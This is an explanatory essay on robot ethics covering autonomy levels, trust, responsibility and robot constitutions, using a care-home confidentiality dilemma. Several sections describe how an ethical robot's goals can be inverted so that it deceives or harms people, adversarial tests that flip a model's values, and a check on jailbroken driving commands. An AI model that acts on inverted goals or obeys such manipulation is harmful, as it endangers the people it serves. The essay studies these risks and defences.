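# Trust, autonomy and responsibility when robots make ethical decisions

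## What does it mean for a robot to make an ethical decision?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects actions and carries them out physically. It makes an ethical decision when it chooses between actions that differ in whom they help, harm or wrong. The study of such decisions is called robot ethics or machine ethics, and it draws on philosophy, engineering, psychology and law. It covers how far robots should act on their own, when people can trust them to do so, and who is responsible if a robot's choice hurts someone.

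Suppose a robot in a care home brings residents water and medicine, talks with them, and sends messages to the nurse on duty. One evening a resident tells it that she has skipped her tablets and asks it not to tell the nurse. The robot has to choose what to do without anyone approving its choice first. If it keeps quiet, she may fall ill. If it reports her, it betrays the confidence of an adult who is ordinarily free to refuse a tablet.

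The case is invented. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a similar one set in 2036, in which humanoid robots fetch residents water for their pills. Most robots at work in late 2026 do far less. Factories had about five million in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and most repeat a single task. Other robots move goods around warehouses, clean floors and assist surgeons. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, but the federation adds in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that humanoids often still need a person to operate them remotely. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of robots acting alone among strangers. Waymo's were open to riders in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo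 expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. They completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

### Five stages of a decision

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* (2016), divide what happens inside such a robot into five stages. In the care home they would run roughly like this:

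1. The robot obtains information. Its microphone picks up the resident's words and its camera picks up the tablets still in the cup.
2. It analyses the information. It matches the tablets to her prescription and classes her words as an admission plus a request for secrecy.
3. It generates alternatives and works out where each might lead. It could say nothing, message the nurse, urge her to take the tablets now, or warn her that it will tell the nurse at bedtime unless she does.
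4. It selects one alternative.
5. It acts on the selection, by sending the message, speaking to her, or rolling on to the next room.

Alaieri and Vellino place the ethical part of a decision in generating alternatives and choosing among them. The earlier stages can also go badly wrong, but mistakes there are factual. A robot that mishears the resident and reports that she missed a dose she took has wronged her, even though its standards of right and wrong may be sound.

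Generating alternatives matters because a robot can choose only from the options it produces, whatever moral theory it then applies to them. If it considers only "report" and "do not report", it will not ask the resident why she doesn't want the tablets, which a thoughtful nurse might try first.

A moral theory guides the robot's selection of an action, and Alaieri and Vellino consider two. A utilitarian robot compares the overall benefit of each action's consequences, so it might keep quiet about a missed vitamin but report a missed blood thinner. A deontological robot follows duties that hold whatever the consequences. Alaieri and Vellino take these duties from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules, which include "do not deceive", "keep your promises" and "do your duty". These rules can conflict, and Alaieri and Vellino give the example of a promise to keep a secret. Suppose the care-home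 robot has promised a resident not to reveal that she missed her tablets, and the nurse later asks whether she took them. Answering "yes" would deceive the nurse, answering "no" would break the promise, and refusing to answer would more or less give the secret away. A robot that follows rules therefore still needs a method for settling conflicts between them, whether its engineers program that method from the top down or the robot learns it from the bottom up.

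Analysing facts and making a moral choice are not as separate as the five stages make them seem. Classifying whether the resident forgot her tablets or refused them is partly a moral matter, because a competent adult's refusal has a moral weight that forgetfulness lacks. A robot that records every missed dose as "forgot" has therefore made part of the ethical decision before it generates any alternatives.

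### Autonomy and its levels

Alaieri and Vellino call a robot autonomous if it can operate without external intervention and respond appropriately to a wide variety of situations. By this definition, Baxter, a factory robot that repeats very specific tasks, has only a little autonomy because it cannot handle unpredictable situations. In *Ethics and Trust*, a seminar report edited by Fisher, List and colleagues (2019), the roboticist Raja Chatila similarly calls a system autonomous only in a given domain and for given tasks, as long as it can still accomplish them when its environment changes. The care-home robot might manage the evening medicine round on its own but be unable to operate in the car park.

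Some writers reserve the word "autonomous" for a robot that makes all its decisions without human intervention. Alaieri and Vellino prefer to call such a robot independent as well as autonomous. The care-home robot may deal with confidences by itself but wait for a nurse's instruction before it hands out a new drug. In their terms, it is autonomous in part of its work but not independent.

Philosophers usually use "autonomy" differently, to mean self-government. An autonomous person sets her own ends and acts on reasons she endorses. The resident is autonomous in this sense, which is why her refusal matters. The robot can operate unsupervised all night without having any ends of its own. The word is confusing enough that ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms.

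Engineers describe degrees of autonomy with scales. The best-known general scale has ten levels. Most later work uses the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human makes every decision and takes every action without help |
| 2 | The machine offers a full set of alternatives |
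| 3 | The machine narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The machine suggests one |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The machine gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The machine acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | The machine acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
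| 10 | The machine decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The resident's request fits this scale awkwardly. At Level 5 the robot would ask the nurse to approve its choice, but asking her whether to keep the secret would reveal it. Giving her a chance to veto the choice at Level 6, or notifying her of it at Level 7, would also reveal the secret. At Level 8 the robot would keep the secret only until the nurse asked. If the nurse is its supervisor, a robot that can keep a confidence from her is working at Level 9 or above, even if its other duties are modest.

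A machine can also operate at several levels at once. Parasuraman and colleagues apply the levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a robot might monitor the tablets entirely by itself but only suggest what to do about them. Alaieri and Vellino's five stages are close to these four functions, except that deciding is split into generating alternatives and selecting one.

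Road vehicles have their own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, through driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3) and high automation (4) to full automation (5). The large step is from Level 2, where the human still does part of the driving, to Level 3, where the system does all of it while switched on. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with a failure. A Level 3 system might drive in heavy motorway traffic, but a person must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system brings the car to safety itself, though it operates only within set limits, such as a mapped city centre. A driverless taxi service confined to certain cities is an example of Level 4, while a Level 5 system would operate without such limits.

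SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the duties each party has under the system's design, whether or not the party performs them. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, including the duty to watch the road.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats the level of automation and the level of human control as separate dimensions and aims for designs that score high on both. He rejects the idea, which both scales can suggest, that a machine gains autonomy only as people lose control. The care home could come near Shneiderman's goal if the resident and the nurse agreed in advance which confidences the robot may keep. The robot would then act alone that evening on a question they had already settled.

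### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

A robot can rank high on either scale without any moral reasoning behind its choices. Chatila goes further and denies that such systems can make ethical decisions, arguing that ethical discernment is more than computation. At the same seminar, the philosopher Thomas Powers argued that a machine does make moral decisions when it applies accepted moral rules to the context they were meant for, even without consciousness or intentions. Much of this disagreement is about how much the word "ethical" should imply. The care-home robot chooses between actions that help or wrong people, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), offers a vocabulary for separating what a robot does from what it understands.

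Moor's weakest category is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive on time. A simple trolley that carries tablets down the corridor would also qualify if it sometimes delivers them late.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. A care-home robot that automatically reports every untouched tablet would also be one, because its designers did the moral thinking and the robot only carries out their decision.

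An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. This robot would weigh the resident's confidence against the danger to her, and would decide differently for a vitamin than for a blood thinner. Moor describes such a machine as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example.

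Moor thought robotics should aim at explicit ethical agents, since full ones might never exist and implicit ones were not enough. Alaieri and Vellino similarly require an ethical robot's actions to come from a process that morally obligates it to perform them, but their own example doesn't meet this requirement. They say that a car that detects pedestrians and stops for them behaves ethically from a utilitarian point of view. A car can do that with a built-in reflex, and Moor would probably class it as an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine.

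Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and requires only that an explicit agent have general principles or "act as if it had" them. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to Moor's whole classification on the grounds that the weaker "agents" are not agents at all. Moor's categories still work as a description of machines despite that objection, but they are harder to defend as a basis for arguing that a robot is partly to blame.

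In 2009 Moor called even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot futuristic, but that description is now out of date. General-purpose AI models can run robots, as Rachman and colleagues describe, and such a model can make the case both for keeping the resident's secret and for telling. Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence mainly by the justifications it gives, and some current systems would do respectably on that test. It is much harder to establish whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its choice.

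A robot's competence to make a decision does not settle whether it should make it. Moor points out that a person would, with good reason, rather choose her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it for her.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot when something is at stake. It is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A night nurse with thirty residents may distrust the robot but still rely on its reports because nobody else is there to check the tablets. Another nurse may trust the robot but never need to use it.

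A robot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make it deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. In the seminar report that Fisher and colleagues edited, the computer scientist Kerstin Eder says that trust is subjective and that people gain and lose it over time, but that a system's trustworthiness should be demonstrable. The resident who confides in a robot that forwards every conversation to the office is trusting an untrustworthy robot. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how well the robot performs.

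The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes capacity trust in a robot, the belief that it is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. The political theorist Kai Spiekermann draws a related distinction based on how people react to failure. They feel disappointed if they expected only reliability, but betrayed if they expected commitment. The resident has grounds for disappointment if the care-home robot mishears her and sends a garbled report, and for feeling betrayed if it promises silence and then messages the nurse.

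But the nurse also trusts the robot to be honest with her about her patients, so if it stays silent to honour the resident's moral trust, it may violate the nurse's. Even a robot that everyone considers competent can have no action available that both women would regard as loyal.

### Senses of responsibility

Suppose the robot keeps the secret, the tablets protected the resident against strokes, and she has a stroke in the night. The question of who is responsible has several answers, depending on what "responsible" means.

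Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not one is at fault. The robot's silence and the resident's own decision both contributed. Role responsibility comes with a position. The nurse on duty is responsible for the medicine round because that is her job, even on a night when nothing goes wrong. Alaieri and Vellino, who take these two senses from the philosopher Marek Jarvik, think machines can have both. Their example of role responsibility is a bank's fraud-detection system, whose task is to block suspicious payments. SAE International's levels of driving automation assign roles in much the same way.

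Jarvik's remaining category, "liability responsibility", concerns who deserves praise or blame. Dividing it further is useful because blame and legal liability often don't coincide. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a wrong. Answerability means owing others an account of one's conduct and the reasons for it. Liability means a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to punishment. The manager of the care home may be answerable to the family, and have to explain why a robot was taking confidences from patients at all, even if there is a good explanation. The company that runs the home may have to pay compensation even though no individual in it deserves blame.

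Blameworthiness is the most demanding of these, and philosophers usually attach two conditions to it that go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and was not forced. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might result. A nurse meets both conditions if she had seen the robot withhold reports before and could have changed the setting. If nobody had told her that the robot could withhold reports, she meets neither, unless it was her job to find out.

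The same conditions apply to designers. Alaieri and Vellino cite rules from the Ad Hoc Committee on Responsible Computing, under which the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its "foreseeable effects". The word "foreseeable" corresponds to the knowledge condition. Moor would call the robot causally responsible and have it repaired.

### The robot that learns

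The problem that Alaieri and Vellino pose arises when a robot acts on what it has learned instead of on rules that someone wrote for it. Suppose the care-home robot has spent a year learning from experience which confidences to keep. It has learned to stay silent about missed tablets without any engineer deciding that it should, and next month it may learn a different policy.

Alaieri and Vellino argue that a robot bears more of the responsibility for its actions when people haven't programmed its choices. If they have, responsibility lies with its makers and users. If the robot selects among alternatives in a way that no human fixed beforehand, and learns from its mistakes, they think it should count as responsible, much as a child comes to be. But the learning that helps make the robot responsible also makes its behavior harder to predict and explain, and they hold that people need to be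 able to do both if they are to trust its ethical decisions.

The responsibility half of the argument is weaker. When a robot learns its own rules, its designers lose some control and foresight, which weakens the case for blaming them, but it doesn't follow that the robot gains the control and foresight they lost. The result may instead be a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Alaieri and Vellino's leading example counts against them. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, some of whom coaxed it into racist remarks in 2016. They report that many people blamed Tay, but they conclude that it was blameless because it had no intention to offend.

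Their case on trust is stronger. They observe that a robot can make the right choice and still look wrong to someone who cannot follow the calculation. If the care-home robot stays silent because one missed dose of this particular tablet is harmless, a nurse who finds out will see only that it hid something from her. Without an explanation she cannot assess the decision, so she has no grounds for trusting the next one. Their evidence that learning systems are hard to explain comes from Tay and from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose developers struggled to say why it made particular moves. Neither is a robot, and both are old. But Rachman and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat predictability as a precondition for using robots at all, and calculate that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

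Alaieri and Vellino also ask that a robot apply its principles in a way that is "deterministic and predictable", but a deterministic robot is not necessarily predictable. A trained network can always give the same output for the same input and still surprise everyone who works with it, including its engineers. Predictability matters to the nurse and the resident because they need to know in advance what the robot will do with a secret. A fixed rule such as "report every missed dose" makes this possible, and the resident can learn the rule before she speaks. A learned policy might lead to a more sensible decision in her case, but she would have to confide in the robot to find out what it would do.

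## How are robots built to choose between right and wrong actions?

Engineers can give a robot moral standards from the top down or from the bottom up. In top-down design, people write the standards first, as rules to follow or outcomes to score, and the robot applies them to each situation. In bottom-up design, the robot works out its standards from examples or experience. Hybrid designs combine the two. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen popularised these terms in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). In *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, Alaieri and Vellino similarly sort robots into those that follow fixed laws, those that compute consequences and those that learn.

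The care-home robot would treat the resident's secret differently under each design, and what she skipped also matters. Suppose she skips a blood thinner that protects her against strokes on one evening and a vitamin on another. The robot can say nothing, urge her to take the tablet, or message the nurse.

### Rules and the ethical governor

The most literal top-down design gives the robot rules that require some actions and forbid others, and permits everything else. Two rules can apply to the same action, so the robot also needs a way to settle conflicts between them.

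The roboticist Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known example in the late 2000s for armed military robots. His "ethical governor" is a separate piece of software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the weapons that would carry it out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through four steps:

1. It turns the sensor data about the target and its surroundings into statements that the rules can use, such as "the target is inside a cemetery".
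2. It checks the proposal against prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It looks for an obligation, usually in the rules of engagement for that mission. If nothing requires the robot to fire, it holds fire, even if nothing forbids firing.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for an option that is proportionate to the military aim. If there is none, it blocks the shot.

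Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one mission, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because attacks there were prohibited.

Suppose the care-home robot has a governor of this kind, with one prohibition, "do not pass on what a competent resident tells you in confidence", and one obligation, "report missed doses of high-risk drugs". On the evening the resident misses a vitamin, only the prohibition applies, so the robot says nothing. On the evening the resident misses a blood thinner, both rules apply. Arkin's scheme ranks prohibitions above obligations, so the robot still says nothing and the resident goes to bed unprotected.

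That ranking makes sense for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. A care robot has no such default, because staying silent can also hurt someone. The designers could add an exception for serious danger, but someone would have to list the drugs and doses that count as serious, and any errors in the list would carry over to the robot's decisions. Arkin and Jaeeun Shim later adapted the governor for a care robot that steps in when a conversation between a person with Parkinson's disease and a carer goes wrong.

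A governor is easy to predict if its facts are correct. The nurse can read the two rules and work out what the robot will do about a vitamin. Afterwards, an engineer can name the rule that blocked or required the action, which is why Alaieri and Vellino regard explicit rules as a transparent basis for a decision. It is also fairly clear whose morality the robot applies. For Arkin's robots, it came from the states that agreed the laws of war and the commanders who set the rules of engagement, and engineers translated both into logic. In the care home, it would come from whoever wrote the confidentiality policy.

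### The consequence engine

Engineers who give a robot rules have to anticipate the situations it will meet. A robot can instead predict the results of each possible action and compare them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that this method is more practical because engineers can estimate consequences with a simulator, whereas it is much harder to see how they would build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

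Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built such a machine and called its core a consequence engine. The robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings. For each action it could take next, it runs the simulation forward and scores the danger to everyone involved, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Write r for the resulting danger to the robot and h for the danger to the human. The robot then follows one rule:

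- If h is the same for every action, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action with the lowest h, whatever happens to r.

Their example has a robot and a person both heading towards a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot (r) | Danger to human (h) | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
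| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

The robot goes right, because that action has the lowest value of h, 4, and deliberately collides with the person to keep her out of the hole. If it looked after only itself, it would stand still or go left.

Under this rule, any difference in the human's danger, however small, outweighs everything else. That is harmless beside a hole but awkward in a care home. Suppose the designers score the danger to the resident like this:

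| Robot's action | Blood thinner | Vitamin |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 8 | 1 |
| Urge her to take it | 4 | 1 |
| Message the nurse | 1 | 0 |

Messaging the nurse has the lowest score on both evenings, so the robot reports her even for a missed vitamin. The table has no score for betraying her confidence. If the designers add 2 points to messaging the nurse for that betrayal, the robot still reports the blood thinner (3 against 4 and 8) but no longer reports the vitamin (2 against 1). If they add 4 points, it stops reporting the blood thinner as well and urges her to take it. Most of the moral question is now whether to add 2 points or 4, and the simulator can't help the designers decide. Dignum (2017) points out in *Responsible Autonomy* that a machine that aims at the best outcome needs a definition of "best", and that societies rank values such as health and wealth differently.

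### One robot and two people to save

Winfield and colleagues tested the design with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and had a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck was the ethical robot, and another, which could not sense the hole, stood in for the human. Every half second, the ethical robot's software simulated about 30 possible moves, up to ten seconds ahead. When alone in the arena, the ethical robot always steered round the hole. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot intercepted it in every run.

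The researchers then added a second proxy human, so that two were heading for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014) reports the results in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. In 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save one, but it often started towards one proxy, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither.

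The team chose not to program a rule for breaking ties, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it, and partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it meant that small differences in starting position and timing decided which proxy the robot saved, and in 42% of runs it saved neither. Even a crude rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" would probably have done better. Choosing at random between two wrongs, an option Dignum discusses, would also have ended the hesitation, but she thinks nobody could then be accountable for the choice.

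The care-home robot could get stuck in the same way if it gave nearly equal scores to telling the nurse and urging the resident to take her tablet. It might begin a message to the nurse, delete it when the resident protests, and begin again when she still doesn't take the tablet.

A consequence engine can therefore be predictable in easy cases and erratic in close ones. Engineers can formally predict some of its behaviour. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an executable model of Winfield's engine and a proof by model checking, a method that searches all the states a program can reach. It reports that the modelled robot selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way whenever it can, but the proof takes the ranking of people and outcomes as given. According to the paper, such a simple ranking is inadequate for many situations, especially for robots in the home,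 where privacy conflicts with reporting.

Afterwards, an engineer can look up the predicted outcomes and scores and tell the nurse that the robot's predicted score was 8 for staying silent and 1 for telling. This explanation is only as reliable as the prediction. The e-pucks had to predict ten seconds of movement across a flat floor, in a world the researchers had programmed in advance. It is much harder to predict whether a resident will have a stroke or stop confiding in anyone.

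### Turning an ethical robot to harm

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. Replacing "lowest" with "highest" in the rule for the hole would make the robot let the person fall every time.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that this is a practical worry. In three experiments, small changes to the outcomes a robot aimed for turned it from helping its partner to behaving competitively or even aggressively. The robot kept its machinery for predicting and evaluating outcomes, and misleading its partner could serve its new aims as well as helping had served the old ones. In the care home, a robot that knows which tablets matter most, and whom each resident trusts, would be well equipped to deceive residents if someone changed its goals.

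Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, but conclude that engineering cannot prevent their misuse and that legislation must. Their experiments used one kind of architecture, but the argument applies more generally, because anyone who can edit a robot's rules or training examples can reverse them too.

### Learning a principle from cases

Both the governor and the consequence engine need people who can state their standards as a rule or a number. People often find it easier to judge a particular case. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a program, GenEth (2014), that starts from such judgments and infers a principle from them:

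1. An ethicist describes a case as a choice between two actions, and rates how far each one satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting a person's wishes.
2. The ethicist states which action is right.
3. The program subtracts one action's ratings from the other's, so that each case becomes a set of differences.
4. It searches for a principle, in the form of minimum differences, that picks the right action in every case. The technique is inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that cover the approved examples and exclude the rejected ones.
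5. If two cases have the same ratings but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or make the ratings finer.

Suppose an ethicist decides that the care-home robot should message the nurse about the blood thinner but not about the vitamin. Messaging rates 2 points better than silence on preventing harm for the blood thinner, and no better for the vitamin. In both cases it rates 2 points worse on respecting the resident's wishes. One principle that fits both decisions is "message the nurse if doing so rates at least 1 point better on preventing harm". A threshold of 2 points would fit equally well. The two versions would give different answers for an antibiotic if the difference was exactly 1 point, and until an ethicist judges such a case, the program's search method determines the answer.

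The Andersons had tried an earlier form of this method on a very similar problem. In 2010 they described a small humanoid robot, a Nao, that reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to accept a refusal and when to notify a doctor. It weighed the patient's autonomy against the harm a missed dose could cause and the benefit the patient would lose. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote that this Nao and Winfield's e-pucks were the only robots they knew of with even limited moral principles, since all other work had been theoretical or simulated.

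GenEth is a hybrid in practice, because people supply the duties and the program learns how to balance them. To test it, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. That is a respectable result, but one of the five was the project's own ethicist, and care-home residents might answer differently from ethicists.

The learned principle is short enough to read, so a nurse could check it against cases she cares about before the robot starts work. Afterwards, the robot could justify a report by citing the principle and the most similar case that an ethicist had judged. Neither is possible with a robot that just picks up habits over a year on the ward. Alaieri and Vellino regard a robot that mixes several methods as even more complex.

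They also describe how a learning robot might reuse an old decision when a situation looks like one it has handled before, instead of working through the ethical stages again. This saves time on a delivery route. In the care home, though, a robot that kept quiet about last month's vitamin might do the same about this month's blood thinner, unless it had stored the detail that distinguishes the two cases.

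### Foundation models and robot constitutions

The governor, the consequence engine and GenEth are now historical systems. They worked in narrow settings and needed someone to describe the situation in terms the program could handle. Laboratories have since turned to foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad collections of text, images and other data and can do many tasks. Current robots of this type often use one model to plan and talk with people and another to turn camera images and instructions into movement. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe Google's planning model as "a high-level brain for robots".

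A foundation model can make moral judgments before anyone gives it a rule, because its training data contain many. Developers then steer it with a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that they add before each request. Some older methods remain. The care-home humanoids that Rachman and colleagues imagine would generate possible outcomes and choose the safest plan, much as the e-puck robots did.

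In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) produced constitutions largely by machine. They began with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. One model edited a danger into each picture, such as a small child standing next to the robot, and another wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, together with rules against the bad ones. Software then merged the rules into a list, adding a new one only if it did not repeat or contradict those already there.

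They also had a model amend the rules. It generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and repeated this. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended version allows for minimising harm.

To test this, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question presents a scene and an instruction, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable or violates the model's constitution. Some questions are based on hospital injury reports. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments. In an adversarial version, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey any constitution it had. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

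| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines appealing to a good person's judgment, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is thus an average of normal and hostile conditions. In normal conditions, a constitution added only a few points, and the two-line appeal to a good person did slightly better than the long list. The long list was most useful when the model's own values were inverted. This partly answers Vanderelst and Winfield, since specific written rules can limit the damage when something corrupts the underlying model, though they don't protect against a person who rewrites the rules.

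The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of constitutions because, without one, the model was asked whether an instruction was desirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question than whether it breaks a rule.

### What a constitution does with a secret

One of the generated constitutions has 64 rules, and several bear on the resident's request. The robot should "communicate any potential issues or concerns to the appropriate personnel" (rule 5), which means telling the nurse. It should also respect the privacy of others (rule 12) and obtain consent before acting (rule 17), both of which favour silence. In unfamiliar situations it should seek guidance from human supervisors (rule 6), but the supervisor here is the nurse. Rule 1 puts people's safety and well-being first, so the model would probably report the blood thinner, but it might or might not report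 the vitamin.

Asimov's laws resolve more of this case. Under the Second Law, the robot must obey the resident's request unless doing so would let her come to harm. Under a strict definition of harm, the robot would report every missed tablet that would have done her any good.

The wording of a constitution determines less of a robot's behaviour than it seems to, because the model has to interpret it. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system refused to let someone cut a banana because it considered the banana a fragile item. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it considered a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues were less willing to call this second objection an error, because people disagree about eating animals. A nurse can read the 64 rules in advance, but she would have to test the robot on many secrets, with different tablets and excuses, to know how it will apply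 the rules to a secret.

Reading the rules in advance is not always realistic either. The constitution that scored 84.3% is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this is very long for people to read and analyse. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3%. For a care home, the shorter version seems worth the loss of two percentage points, since a manager could read it in a quarter of an hour.

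These systems can easily generate an explanation that includes a one-sentence reason, the rule applied and a safer instruction. This is far more useful to a nurse than a score of 8, provided that the stated reason is what produced the answer.

The people who shaped the moral content are harder to identify than with a governor. A model drafted the rules, its developers shaped the judgment it used to draft them, and paid raters or volunteers supplied the verdicts that count as correct. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use and decline to recommend a universal one. They note that a factory might want its robots to freeze when humans come near, while a hospital needs robots that can work beside people.

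They also suggest running the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body. This is like Arkin's governor, with a language model in place of the logic. They did not build the full system, but they tried the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The check caught all seven commands with some constitutions. It also did so with no constitution, when the prompt made the model reason step by step and warned it about trickery, so checking the command a second time may matter as much as the rules. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier alone.

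### Scores since 2025

The tests have become harder, and the models have improved. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 tests. Leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scene, but top models scored only 74% at judging how a proposed action would change the risk. On picture tests of whether models respected a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it could lift, every model violated those limits at least 30% of the time.

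In more recent tests, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time and scored 93.0% on detecting people within a metre, according to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026). Its predecessor from April had scored 47.2% and 51.1%. Anthropic's Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 95.9% and 77.1%. These tests differ from the original ASIMOV questions, so the earlier 84.3% and the new 97.9% are not directly comparable.

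With the July release, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planning model while it directs a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner must refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot in an emergency, withhold tasks that the movement model cannot perform, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

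Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for turning vision and language into action. Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can manipulate a robot's model into misbehaving. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. A high score would matter in a care home, where a visitor might try to persuade a robot to hand over someone else's pills.

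A robot could do very well on all of this and still mishandle a secret. One ASIMOV-2.0 question resembles the care-home case. A three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the robot could tell her at once. The question is whether telling her reduces the danger, so the model does not have to consider whether telling would wrong anyone, which with a toddler it plainly wouldn't. Jindal and colleagues also had five people rate each written case and discarded those on which the raters disagreed too much. That is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it removes contested cases, and the resident's secret would very likely be among them.

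Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgments do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,632 tasks, 540 of which follow a situation over a longer period. The care-home robot would also need this longer kind of test, because after agreeing to say nothing, it still has to notice if the resident skips the next dose or starts to slur her words.

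Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical purposes, including healthcare, so for now the robot's designers almost certainly could not use it for a medicine round.

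## Do people trust a robot more or less as it becomes more autonomous?

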